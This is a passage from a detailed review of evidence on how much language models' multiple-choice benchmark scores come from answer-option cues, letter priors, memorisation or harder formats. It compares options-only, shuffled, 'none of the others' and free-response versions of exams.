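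Medical questions are harder to reconstruct, since many describe a particular patient. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked 12 models to write the missing question for 2,576 medical items, and had another model judge whether each result tested the same thing as the original. The best model succeeded on 26.8% and the weakest on 9.3%. In a sample of 120 successes, two AI raters agreed that 107 could have been inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. They found none with a distinctive detail that could only have come from memory, but the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details, which made such details less likely to appear.

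The models also scored higher on the questions they could reconstruct (88.4%) than on the others (81.0%). This association disappeared when Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, so the gap probably arises because questions that are easy to reconstruct are also easier to answer, rather than because familiarity helps.

### Questions about an invented organ

Griot and colleagues kept the questions but removed the knowledge needed to answer them, by testing models on an imaginary organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook and wrote four-option questions from it in the style of the American medical licensing exam, 488 in all. They then translated the textbooks and questions into French. None of the tested models had been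 trained on the textbooks, so K in the accuracy formula is zero and the score is g, the hit rate on unknown questions.

The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions and said they had mostly guessed because so many questions depended on made-up terms. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 points, so the physicians may have done slightly better than chance, but their advantage was far smaller than the models'.

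Griot and colleagues then gave DeepSeek-V3 the options without the questions, and its score fell from 70.1% to 46.5%. So the options alone accounted for a little under half of its lead over chance. Asking the model to reason step by step barely changed either score.

Three patterns recurred in the model's reasoning. It included invented facts, for example that ultrasound of the Glianorex was the best test for one of the organ's diseases. It applied facts about real diseases to the fictional ones. It also used exam technique explicitly. In one case the reasoning was that highly specific answers are often correct when the others are generic, and in another that the right option was the one that looked most "constructed". The model had no measurable bias towards long options.

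The most serious doubt about the study is that language models wrote the questions. HellaSwag shows how badly machine-written options can give the answer away. As precautions, Griot and colleagues balanced the positions of the right answers, used two different models as writers, and had the physicians rate the questions, which got almost full marks for quality. But both models were trained on much the same kind of text. If one model invents the function of a hormone in an imaginary gland, another may pick that function over the distractors simply because it would have written something similar. The score would then partly measure how similar the two models are, and people couldn't use that clue. The physicians' scores fit this explanation, since physicians could have used ordinary exam cues too.

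Another objection is that inferring an answer from a question's wording is partly reasoning. A doctor who met a new autoimmune disease would also start from what is known about the others. But the physicians had that knowledge and still scored 27%, so general medical principles can't have been enough, unless the physicians gave up too soon. Griot and colleagues suggest repeating the test with clinical findings published after the models' training data ends. The new test would also need questions written by people, to remove the doubt about the options.

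Models that scored higher on MedQA, a benchmark of real licensing questions, also tended to score higher on the English Glianorex questions (R² = 0.60). Griot and colleagues take this as a sign that some progress on medical benchmarks comes from better pattern recognition. It could equally mean that more capable models are better at both medicine and guessing.

### How much of a normal score comes from cues

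A model that can find the answer without the question doesn't necessarily do so when it has the question. Suppose a model scores 50% when it sees only the four options. If it guesses at random whenever the options don't reveal the answer, they must reveal it on a third of the questions (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.50). On those questions it gains 75 points over guessing, or 25 points averaged over the whole test. Cues in the options could therefore add at most 25 points to its normal score, which would happen only if the model knew none of the answers they reveal, and they would add nothing if it knew all of them.

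Between these limits lies the case where knowing an answer and being able to guess it from the options are unrelated. With *h* as the options-only score and *A* as the normal score, and assuming perfect option binding,

K = (A − h)/(1 − h)

and the inflation formula given earlier, with *h* in place of g, puts the points that cues add at (1 − K)(h − 0.25).

The table applies this to three of the results above, in percent and percentage points.

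| Model and test | Options only | With question | Most that cues could add | Added if unrelated to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Iranian medical exams | 35.6 | 82.4 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-72B, MMLU | 48.8 | 82.7 | 23.8 | 8.0 |
| InternLM-2.5-7B, HellaSwag | 74.9 | 89.2 | 49.9 | 21.5 |

The last column is probably too high for knowledge exams. *BenchMarker* reports that models are much more accurate on questions they can answer from the options, so the two abilities overlap heavily. The table also counts some legitimate inference about the missing question as cues. On questions that *BenchMarker* judged to contain a real shortcut, accuracy was if anything slightly lower.

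Two other findings suggest that models rely on cues less when they can read the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) ranked base models on commonsense questions with high options-only scores, and again on a set built so that the options alone don't give away the answer. The two rankings were very similar (Kendall's tau of 0.88, where 1 means the same order). But rankings can stay the same while every score is inflated. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, models given the question still mentioned shallow cues, but usually after solving it.

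SuperGPQA was an exception. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R had to answer immediately, they scored almost as well without the question as with it. On a test that hard, cues in the answer choices could account for much of the score. The gap between the two scores widened when the models could reason first.

Cao and colleagues tried to delete the questions that models could answer from the options alone. They showed each model a question's options in four shuffled orders and flagged the question if the model was right at least twice. After they deleted the flagged questions, MMLU scores fell by 12 to 19 points. This drop overstates the effect of cues, because a model guessing at random would be right at least twice in four attempts 26% of the time. With 17 models, luck alone would flag a large share of good questions. On C-Eval, too few questions remained to be worth scoring.

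### The link to exam-format text

Options-only scores show that models can exploit the options, but not where they learned to do so. Much of the skill seems to come with general ability. Balepur and colleagues found that options-only scores rose with size across three Llama 2 models trained on the same data, so exposure to the exam format can't explain the difference. Nananukul and Kejriwal likewise found a correlation of 0.87 between models' exam scores and their ability to reconstruct questions.

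General ability doesn't fully explain scores without the question. MiniCPM3-4B, a small Chinese model, did worse than Llama 3 70B on CMMLU with the questions but better without them. The Llama 3 models also did much better on English benchmarks than on Chinese ones when shown only the options. Something in the training data must explain MiniCPM3's advantage, and Chinese exam pages are an obvious candidate. They could have taught the model exam habits or contained the test's questions.

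The most direct way to find out whether a model can learn usable cues from exam questions is to train it on the options from some questions and test it on the options from others. Balepur and colleagues did this with T5-Large, an older model with less general knowledge than the ones they had prompted. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed near the baseline on ARC. This suggests that ARC contains few cues simple enough to learn from other exam questions, although ARC's much smaller training set may not have given the model enough examples. If ARC does contain few such cues, the large models' success on it would come mostly from knowledge and inference.

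A stronger model can learn more from the same kind of training. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on options alone and found that it scored well on held-out questions from several popular benchmarks. The small DeBERTa model also beat chance on some of them, but on the ten-option tests it failed to learn even its training examples, which the researchers attributed to difficulty linking so many options to their labels. Qwen3-4B could also use its own knowledge to infer the questions, so its score doesn't isolate cues the way T5's does.

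Cao and colleagues argue that contamination is the main cause of high options-only scores. They trained models directly on test questions and measured options-only accuracy every 10 steps. Accuracy rose steadily, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 with training steps on three benchmarks, and ended close to the best scores any of the 17 models had reached. This shows that contamination is enough to produce such scores, but it isn't necessary, at least on HellaSwag, where T5 came within 3 points of InternLM-2.5-7B after training only on the benchmark's practice questions.

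In their most useful experiment, they trained a model on questions from 15 subjects. They then tested it, with the questions removed, on those subjects and on 15 others from the same benchmark, which served as a control.

| Model and benchmark | Trained subjects, before | Trained subjects, after | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 30.8 | 63.1 | 27.7 | 36.5 |
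| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU | 33.3 | 62.9 | 32.0 | 34.4 |

The large gains that Cao and colleagues emphasise, on the trained subjects, came mostly from having seen the questions. The other subjects are more relevant to the effect of exam-format text, because the models had practised on exam questions but not on these ones. Llama 2 7B still gained 8.8 points there. By the formulas above, it knew about 21% of the MMLU answers before this training. If it used its new skill on every question it didn't know, its normal score would rise by about 7 points, which is as large as the newer models' lead on MMLU at equal compute.

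That is an upper estimate, and test-wiseness may not be the only cause. The practice may also have improved Llama 2 7B's option binding. Training on one MMLU subject could teach facts that help with another, since some subjects are closely related, such as high-school and college biology. Llama 3 8B gained only 2.4 points on the Chinese exams, so the effect varies widely.

Meerkat and Internist, the medical models whose training included exam questions, both outscored their base model on the English version of the Glianorex test. The Glianorex is a fictional organ, so they can't have learned facts about it. But neither model improved in French, although translation should preserve option binding and most of the cues in the options. Griot and colleagues suggest that training without French text may have weakened the models' French. They also wrote the test by the same method that Meerkat's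 developers had used for some of its training questions, so Meerkat may have learned patterns particular to machine-written questions.

Nobody seems to have published options-only scores for a model at successive points in pretraining, or for two copies of a model trained with and without quiz pages. The trial that added flashcards to Olmo 3's training data would have suited the second comparison well, because the developers already had copies trained with and without the flashcards. If the flashcards had taught test-wiseness, the copy trained on them should have done better with the questions hidden, and better still on questions about the Glianorex.

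## Changing the letters, the order and the options

Hiding the question is a drastic change to an exam. Researchers can also keep the question and alter the options, since a model that knows the subject shouldn't depend on how an exam labels or orders them. Each alteration removes something different, and most leave the cues in the wording untouched:

| Alteration | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
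|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the options | Memorised letters and order, and any skew in the answer key | Cues in the wording |
| Moving every right answer to one letter | The even spread of right answers that normally hides a letter prior | Cues in the wording |
| Replacing the letters with rare symbols | Familiar labels | Order and wording |
| Adding options | Part of the benefit of guessing | The right answer and its wording |
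| Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers" | The right answer's wording, with any cue or memory attached to it | The distractors |

### When a letter prior helps

A letter prior, meaning a preference for one answer letter regardless of content, usually lowers a model's score because it can override what the model knows. Even a model that always chooses B scores only 25% when the correct answers are spread evenly across four letters. Suppose that, judging by content alone, a model gives iron a probability of 0.40 as the main material in Earth's core, basalt 0.30, magma 0.20 and quartz 0.10. It would choose iron. If it also gives the letter A twice the weight of any other letter, and basalt is at A, basalt's weight rises to 0.60 and the model answers wrongly. The same prior can correct an answer when the model leans towards a distractor and the right option is at A. But a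 model that knows something about the subject is right more often with its first choice than with its second, so when the correct answers are spread evenly, the prior spoils more answers than it corrects.

A skewed key changes this. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest, where B is right 40% of the time and A, C and D are each right 20% of the time. It scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.64 if it always guesses B, 0.55 if it guesses evenly, and 0.52 if it always guesses A. An evaluator can rule out this kind of inflation by counting the letters in the key, or remove it by shuffling the options.

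Correct answers in the major benchmarks are spread roughly evenly across the letters, so exam-format text that taught a model to favour B would lower its scores. Text that weakened an existing preference for one letter would raise them, but that gain wouldn't be inflation, because the model would be choosing by content more often.

### Measuring and correcting letter priors

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* measured letter priors in 20 models, the newest from 2023. On 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 right answers at each letter, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. The researchers also moved every right answer in MMLU to the same letter, with these results in percent correct:

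| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 53.4 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 50.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 67.2 |

Scores swing by up to 31 points, but the average over the four positions is close to the original score. The letter priors therefore barely inflated these models' published MMLU results.

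The letter position at which a model scores highest can also vary with the test set-up. Llama 2 70B scored highest in this experiment when the right answers were at B, but it scored highest with them at C in a similar experiment on the same benchmark in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024).

The 2023 researchers proposed a correction called PriDe, which treats the probability that a model gives to a letter as a product of two parts:

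P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option at that letter)

To estimate the prior, they ask the model each question in a small sample four times, rotating the options so that every option appears once at every letter. They average each letter's log probability over the four rotations. Each letter has held the same four options, so the options' content adds the same amount to every average, and any difference between letters comes from the prior. For the rest of the test, they divide each letter's probability by its estimated prior. The method doesn't require the answer key.

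With a sample of 5% of the questions, PriDe raised average accuracy by 1.2 points on MMLU and 1.3 on ARC-Challenge. If the priors had been inflating scores, removing them would have lowered accuracy. Asking every question in all four rotations of its options and averaging the probabilities raised accuracy more, by 4.9 and 5.7 points, but this also smooths out other inconsistencies in a model's answers.

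Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate those inconsistencies from the letter prior. They tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and rotated the options in the same way. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes with the order. If a model chooses the same option in every rotation, its answers fall once on each letter, so only questions that flip can make the overall use of letters uneven. This gives an exact formula:

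unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the answers that flip

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. The letter prior affects the second factor, and PriDe reduces that factor while barely changing the flip rate. On tests with at least three options, accuracy varied by 16.7 points on average depending on which letter held the right answers. PriDe reduced this range to 9.6 points and raised accuracy by only 0.5.

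Combining the probabilities from each order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. However, the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so a consistent answer is not necessarily correct.

### What shuffling can and can't detect

Shuffling the options exposes a model that has memorised "B" as the answer to a particular question, but not one that picks the longest option, which stays the longest wherever it appears. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) demonstrates this on legal exam questions with the question text hidden. The researchers placed the right answer at each of the four positions in turn, and three models' average accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of their accuracy in the original order. A stable score after shuffling is therefore no evidence against test-wiseness.

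A drop after shuffling can be misleading too. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled MMLU twice and tested ten open models. They reported falls of 6% to 27% of the original score, but their measure counted a question only if the model got it right in both the original and a shuffled version. Guessers rarely manage that. If a model knows some answers and guesses blindly on the rest, the formula from the first section implies that

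share right both times = 1.25 × original score − 0.25

The table compares this prediction with their results, in percent.

| Model | Original score | Predicted share right both times | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3 | 75.4 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 59.3 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7 | 43.4 | 39.8 |

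Ordinary guessing explains the entire drop in the Llama 3 models and most of it in the others, so the results provide little evidence that models had memorised MMLU's order.

Alzahrani and colleagues measured plain accuracy after shuffling the answer options on three MMLU subjects, which they had checked by hand for options such as "both A and B". Across 11 models, scores fell by about 2 points on average, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 6.0. Yi-6B, a Chinese model, fell from third place to ninth. With only about 300 questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

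Shuffling the options can also make a test slightly harder. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU's questions list their options in a logical order, such as numbers from smallest to largest. Test designers recommend a logical order for human examinees because a random one can needlessly hinder weaker students.

Order can affect an answer even when the plausible options stay in place. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave models 20 options per question and identified the few that each model treated as plausible. Rearranging only the others changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, nearly as many as the 17.8% changed by a full shuffle. The plausible options kept their letters and positions, so neither a letter prior nor a memorised letter easily explains these changes.

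### Unfamiliar symbols and extra options

Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the option letters A to D with common symbols such as "$" and "&", and with rare characters that have no natural order. Accuracy fell for every model, and most relied even more on particular labels or positions.

Models that learned option binding from ordinary exams would probably lose points when the labels change, since Olmo and Chinchilla struggled with unusual letters. The loss shows that a model depends on the exam format, but not that its score was inflated, because new labels don't affect the cues in the wording.

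Yi-6B was again unusual, falling from third place to seventh or eighth under rare symbols and under cloze scoring, while Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B moved by no more than two places under any alteration. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that Yi-6B had adapted too closely to the benchmark's style, but they couldn't check because its training data isn't public.

Adding options lowers scores even if the original options are sound. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest scores 55% with four options and 46% with ten. Evaluators need to subtract this 9-point difference before they look for any other effect. The extra options also introduce letters from E onwards, which are rarer in training data, and new distractors that may be harder to reject.

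### Replacing the right answer

The most severe change replaces the right answer, "iron", with "none of the other answers", which is now correct because basalt, magma and quartz are all wrong. A model can no longer pick the right answer by its wording, whether that wording was memorised from a leaked question or stands out as unusually careful.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, did this to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. The private exam is a control for memory, because no model could have trained on its questions. These are the scores on the English versions, in percent correct:

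| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, replaced | Private exam, original | Private exam, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78 | 30 | 75 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

For the first four models, the drop on the private exam is about 60% to 75% as large as the drop on MMLU. If the two exams are otherwise comparable, memorised questions can explain only the remaining 25% to 40% or so of the MMLU drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score dropped as much on the private exam as on MMLU.

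Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that, on average, drops were similar for questions in their original language and in translation. The mean relative drop on MMLU was 57% in the original English and 58% in Spanish, and on the private exam it was about 50% in both languages. They nevertheless describe the drops as larger in the original language and take this as another sign of memorisation.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is well below chance, so the model systematically avoided the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining that "none of the others" is common in exams but seldom right. If so, the model learned a real habit of question writers from exam-format text, and relying on it lowered the score here. In that case, a large drop can be evidence of test-wiseness without showing that test-wiseness raised the original score.

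Replacement can also produce questions with a bad key. Many exam questions ask for the best of several defensible answers, so removing the best one leaves the second best, not nothing. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a clinician check 100 altered questions from MedQA, the benchmark of medical licensing questions. They kept the 68 for which "none of the other answers" was definitely right. Six models reasoned step by step through both versions:

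| Model | Original | Replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

Faulty answer keys can't explain these drops. Each question is worth 1.5 points, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the two reasoning models clearly lost the least. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a drop indicates pattern matching.

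However, the two versions don't require quite the same reasoning. A model can answer the original by picking the most plausible option, but to answer the altered version it has to reject every distractor, or work out the answer unaided and notice that it is missing. A model that correctly rejects each of three distractors 90% of the time, independently, will reject all three only 73% of the time. A student who recognises the right diagnosis but can't quite rule out the others has real but incomplete knowledge, and would lose marks in the same way.

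### Four changes to Polish medical exams

The largest recent study of this kind combines answer replacement with other changes. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, collected more than 38,000 five-option questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, some of them with official English versions. They altered 68% of the questions and tested 21 open models. One change removed the options altogether. The other three worked as follows:

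- Some questions list several statements and offer combinations of them as options. The model instead had to list every true statement.
- Some questions have options such as "answers C and D are correct". The researchers removed these, and the model had to pick every right answer.
- For other questions, they replaced the right answer with "none of the answers is correct".

Over these three changes, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.5 points on the English exams and 31.0 on the Polish ones. The table shows the percentage of questions two models answered correctly on the English version of the final exam for medical graduates.

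| Change | Qwen3.5-122B, original | Qwen3.5-122B, altered | Llama 3.3 70B, original | Llama 3.3 70B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every true statement | 83.5 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 48.6 |
| Pick every right answer | 82.1 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 58.0 |
| Right answer replaced | 89.0 | 57.0 | 82.6 | 14.1 |

Lasik and colleagues also tested six models for contamination, using a detection method on questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of two exams. The contamination estimates were no lower for 2026, even though some of the models, such as Llama 3.3, came out before that edition, so the estimates probably consist largely of false alarms. A web search found few of the graduate exam questions online and none from the doctors' specialist exam. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain drops of 30 points.

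The drops still overstate how much the original format inflated scores, because the first two changes make the task much harder. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time gets the whole list right only 59% of the time. The original options rule out most combinations, so the model could often find the right one even when unsure about a statement. The format helps here by letting the model use partial knowledge rather than tricks.

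Some of the lowest scores probably reflect output problems. Gemma 3 12B got 2.6% of the statement lists right on the Polish graduate exam and 41.3% on the English one. The researchers restricted most models to answering with letters or numbers, and report that this was incompatible with how some models split numbers into tokens. The restriction also kept models from writing out their reasoning first, which may have made it harder to reject all the distractors.

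One small medical model, MediPhi, improved from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish graduate exam when the right answer became "none of the answers is correct", because it chose that option far too often. On the English version, its score fell from 63.5% to 20.1%. How readily a model picks the "none" option can therefore change its score by tens of points in either direction.

### Whether the drops have shrunk

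Shuffling the answer options no longer changes strong models' scores much. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before and 98.7% after, Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% and 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.6% and 98.5%. Small models switched between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of the questions, but about equally in both directions, so their scores hardly changed.

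But near-perfect scores leave little room for an order effect. If a model's answer to a question changes with the order of the options, at least one of its answers must be wrong, so Ok and colleagues calculate that this flip rate can't exceed the number of options times the error rate. For GPT-5 on five-option questions, that limit is about 6%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba that could detect position bias in four commercial models only when their accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%. The same models might therefore still show some order sensitivity on a harder exam.

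Models still have trouble when the right answer is missing. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed right answers and counted how often 11 models still chose a wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent Google model, did best on every benchmark, but it chose a wrong answer for 21% of the unanswerable questions on RACE, 31% on MMLU-Pro and 38% on GPQA. The Qwen models chose one for at least 90% of them on every benchmark. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier drops, but reasoning models handle the problem better than the chat models of 2024 did.

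### Telling the causes of a drop apart

A drop in score can come from lost cues, lost memories of the test or a harder task. The private exam and the clinician's check deal with memorised questions and faulty keys. To test whether models avoid "none of the above", researchers can vary the distractors. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) did this with models built to choose from lists. When every listed choice was a random wrong answer, the models picked "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. With the questions' own distractors, the rate fell to 79% to 88% on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and to 7% to 37% on European human rights cases. Since these models did choose the option when the distractors were random, the lower rates came from the plausibility of the questions' own distractors.

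Giving the altered exam to people who know the subject would show how much harder it had become. If medical graduates also lost 25 points, a similar loss by a model would be weak evidence that it relied on exam technique. Another control is to replace a distractor with "none of the other answers" and keep the right answer. Any loss on that version comes from the new option's presence, since the right answer is still among the options.

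To isolate the effect of losing a cue, a test has to change the cue and keep the answer, as the tests that vary option length do. Finding out whether the model learned the cue from exam-format text would again require copies trained with and without that text. If the copy trained on it learned test-wiseness, that copy should lose more accuracy than the other when the cue is removed. If it learned only option binding, it should keep its lead as long as the letters stay the same.

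## Free-response versions of the same questions

An evaluator can also remove the options and ask the model to write its answer, which is how most people use language models. Raman and colleagues cite a study of conversations that users shared online, in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

Cloze scoring also hides the options, but the evaluator still supplies the candidate answers. In a free-response test, the model must produce the answer itself, so it doesn't need option binding and can't use cues in the options. A model that relies on such cues should therefore score much lower, but other models may too.

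### A gap of 20 points

Suppose a model gets 80% on an exam with four options and 60% when it has to write its answers. The raw gap is 20 points, but some of that comes from guessing. Correcting the multiple-choice score with the formula from the first section gives (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or 73%, which leaves 13 points to explain.

The same comparison works in the other direction. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70% with options, 10 points short of the actual 80%. Raman and colleagues use this version and call the excess "exploitation":

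E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is the score with options, A_FT is the free-text score and k is the number of options. In the example, E is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, which is the 13-point excess on a different scale (0.10/0.75 = 0.133).

If the model gets the same 60 questions in every hundred right both ways, it also gets 20 of the other 40 right when it sees the options, where blind guessing would give it 10. It does as well on those 40 as if it could always rule out two distractors. Test-wiseness could produce the extra 10 correct answers, but there are other explanations:

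- Recognition is easier than recall, as in Frary's spelling example, and a model may know enough about some of the distractors to reject them.
- Options clarify vague questions. "What is the Earth's core made of?" could fairly be answered with "metal" or "a solid inner part and a liquid outer part". A list with basalt, iron, magma and quartz shows what kind of answer the writer wanted.
- Options let a model check a calculation. If its result isn't on the list, it has made a mistake and can try again.
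- Graders make errors, and a grader that rejects correct answers in unexpected wording makes the gap look larger.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* gives a more formal reason to expect a gap. It distinguishes three tasks: discrimination (picking the right answer from a list), verification (judging whether a single proposed answer is right) and generation (producing a right answer). A model that can verify answers can also discriminate, by checking each option in turn. The reverse doesn't hold, because discrimination relies on a guarantee that one option is right. If a question has only one right answer, a model that can generate it can also verify a proposed answer by comparing the two. For such questions, generation is at least as hard as verification, which is at least as hard as discrimination, so even a model with no test-wiseness should do better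 with options.

### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Raman and colleagues measured the gap for 27 models on 15 benchmarks. The models ranged from the small Qwen2.5 3B to OpenAI's o3 and included both reasoning and ordinary chat models. Some benchmarks, such as MMLU, ARC and GPQA, were already multiple-choice. Others, such as the math sets GSM8K and MATH, were free-response tests that other researchers had converted to multiple choice, using wrong answers from 60 open models as distractors.

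The researchers compared five ways of presenting a question:

1. The model sees only the options.
2. The model sees the question and options together, then reasons and answers.
3. The model sees only the question, reasons and writes its answer.
4. The model sees only the question and reasons, and then sees the options and picks a letter immediately.
5. "No other option is correct" replaces one of the options, which is sometimes the right answer.

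Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote free-text answers, and the difference was larger for reasoning models. Nearly every model still scored higher with options after the researchers added credit for lucky guesses to its free-text score. Almost all the reasoning models exceeded 90% with options, while o3 scored 77.34% without them.

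When models reasoned before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good indicator of free-text performance. The multiple-choice advantage therefore seems to come mainly from reasoning while seeing the options. This comparison is cleanest for models that can pick a letter without reasoning again, which most reasoning models can't do. Qwen3 models can, because users can switch their reasoning off, and they gained more than any of the chat models from having the options from the start.

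One innocent explanation for higher scores with options is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer and then picks the nearest option. Reasoning models did this on about 23% of the questions they got right with options and wrong without them. Among chat models, the share ranged from 18% for Qwen2.5 14B to 86% for Gemma 3 12B, so near misses explain most of the difference for some of them.

The 30 to 40 points probably overstate how much the options help, because the grading program was strict. It rounds the reference answer to as many decimal places as the model gave and then requires an exact match. If the reference is 3.14 and the model writes 3.1416, the program marks it wrong. The program compares other answers as algebraic expressions, so it can't recognise "Fe" as another name for iron. The researchers removed questions with phrases such as "which of the following", which cut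 MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130, but a phrase search can't find every question that is vague without its options. Grading is more reliable in the comparison between reasoning before and after the options appear, because both versions end in a letter.

### Matching written answers to a reference

Answer matching uses a second language model to check whether, given the question, the tested model's written answer means the same thing as the reference answer. Because the grader has the reference answer, it doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself, unlike a judge without one.

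*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* tested this on the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can check the answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and the researchers compared each grading method's verdicts with the program's. They measured agreement with Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

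A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Cloze | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching to a reference | 0.98 |

In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the program, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer by itself. When the model had to judge each option separately, accepting the right one and rejecting all the others, it scored about 50%, close to its 52% under answer matching. This suggests much of the multiple-choice advantage comes from seeing the options together and knowing that one of them is right. However, the low agreement of 0.43 means the model often succeeded on different questions in the two tests, so the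 similar averages may be partly a coincidence.

People graded 800 written answers from four models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where no program can check most answers. They also judged whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and had a single right answer. Recent language models agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3 4B came close.

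More than half of the questions failed the check for specificity and a single answer, so vagueness is a serious problem for any free-response version of an exam. But it doesn't explain the whole gap, because accuracy on the GPQA questions that passed still fell by over 20% without the options, with the best model scoring 60%. The questions that passed were more often in science and mathematics, so the result may not hold for law or history.

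Rankings also changed when models had to write their answers. Smaller commercial chat models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while some open models moved down, including Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA. The researchers suggest that developers optimise commercial models for conversation. The open models may also have been trained on more exam-format text, but the rankings alone are not enough to establish this.

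Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models, and it cost less with some graders. Most of the cost comes from generating the answers, and models write more when given options. They typically solve the problem first and, if their answer isn't listed, try again or go through the options one by one. This is direct evidence that models use the list to check their work.

The choice of grader hardly affected the rankings, but the researchers didn't test whether a model could fool a grader by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only under answer matching would arouse suspicion.

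### Medical exams without the options

Medical exams are the most common subject of free-response comparisons. *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval (2024)* introduced an open-ended version of MedQA. DeepSeek-R1 scored modestly lower on it than on the multiple-choice version, while the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B fell noticeably more.

In the newest comparison, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 12 models, some from 2026, on 2,576 medical questions from three benchmarks, with and without the four answer options. The average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to write their answers. The multiple-choice scores in the table are corrected for guessing, and the figures for individual models are calculated from the paper's detailed results.

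| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Free response | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90 | 86 | 66 | 20 |
| Average of 12 models | 82 | 76 | 51 | 25 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86 | 81 | 49 | 33 |
| MedGemma 4B | 79 | 72 | 39 | 33 |

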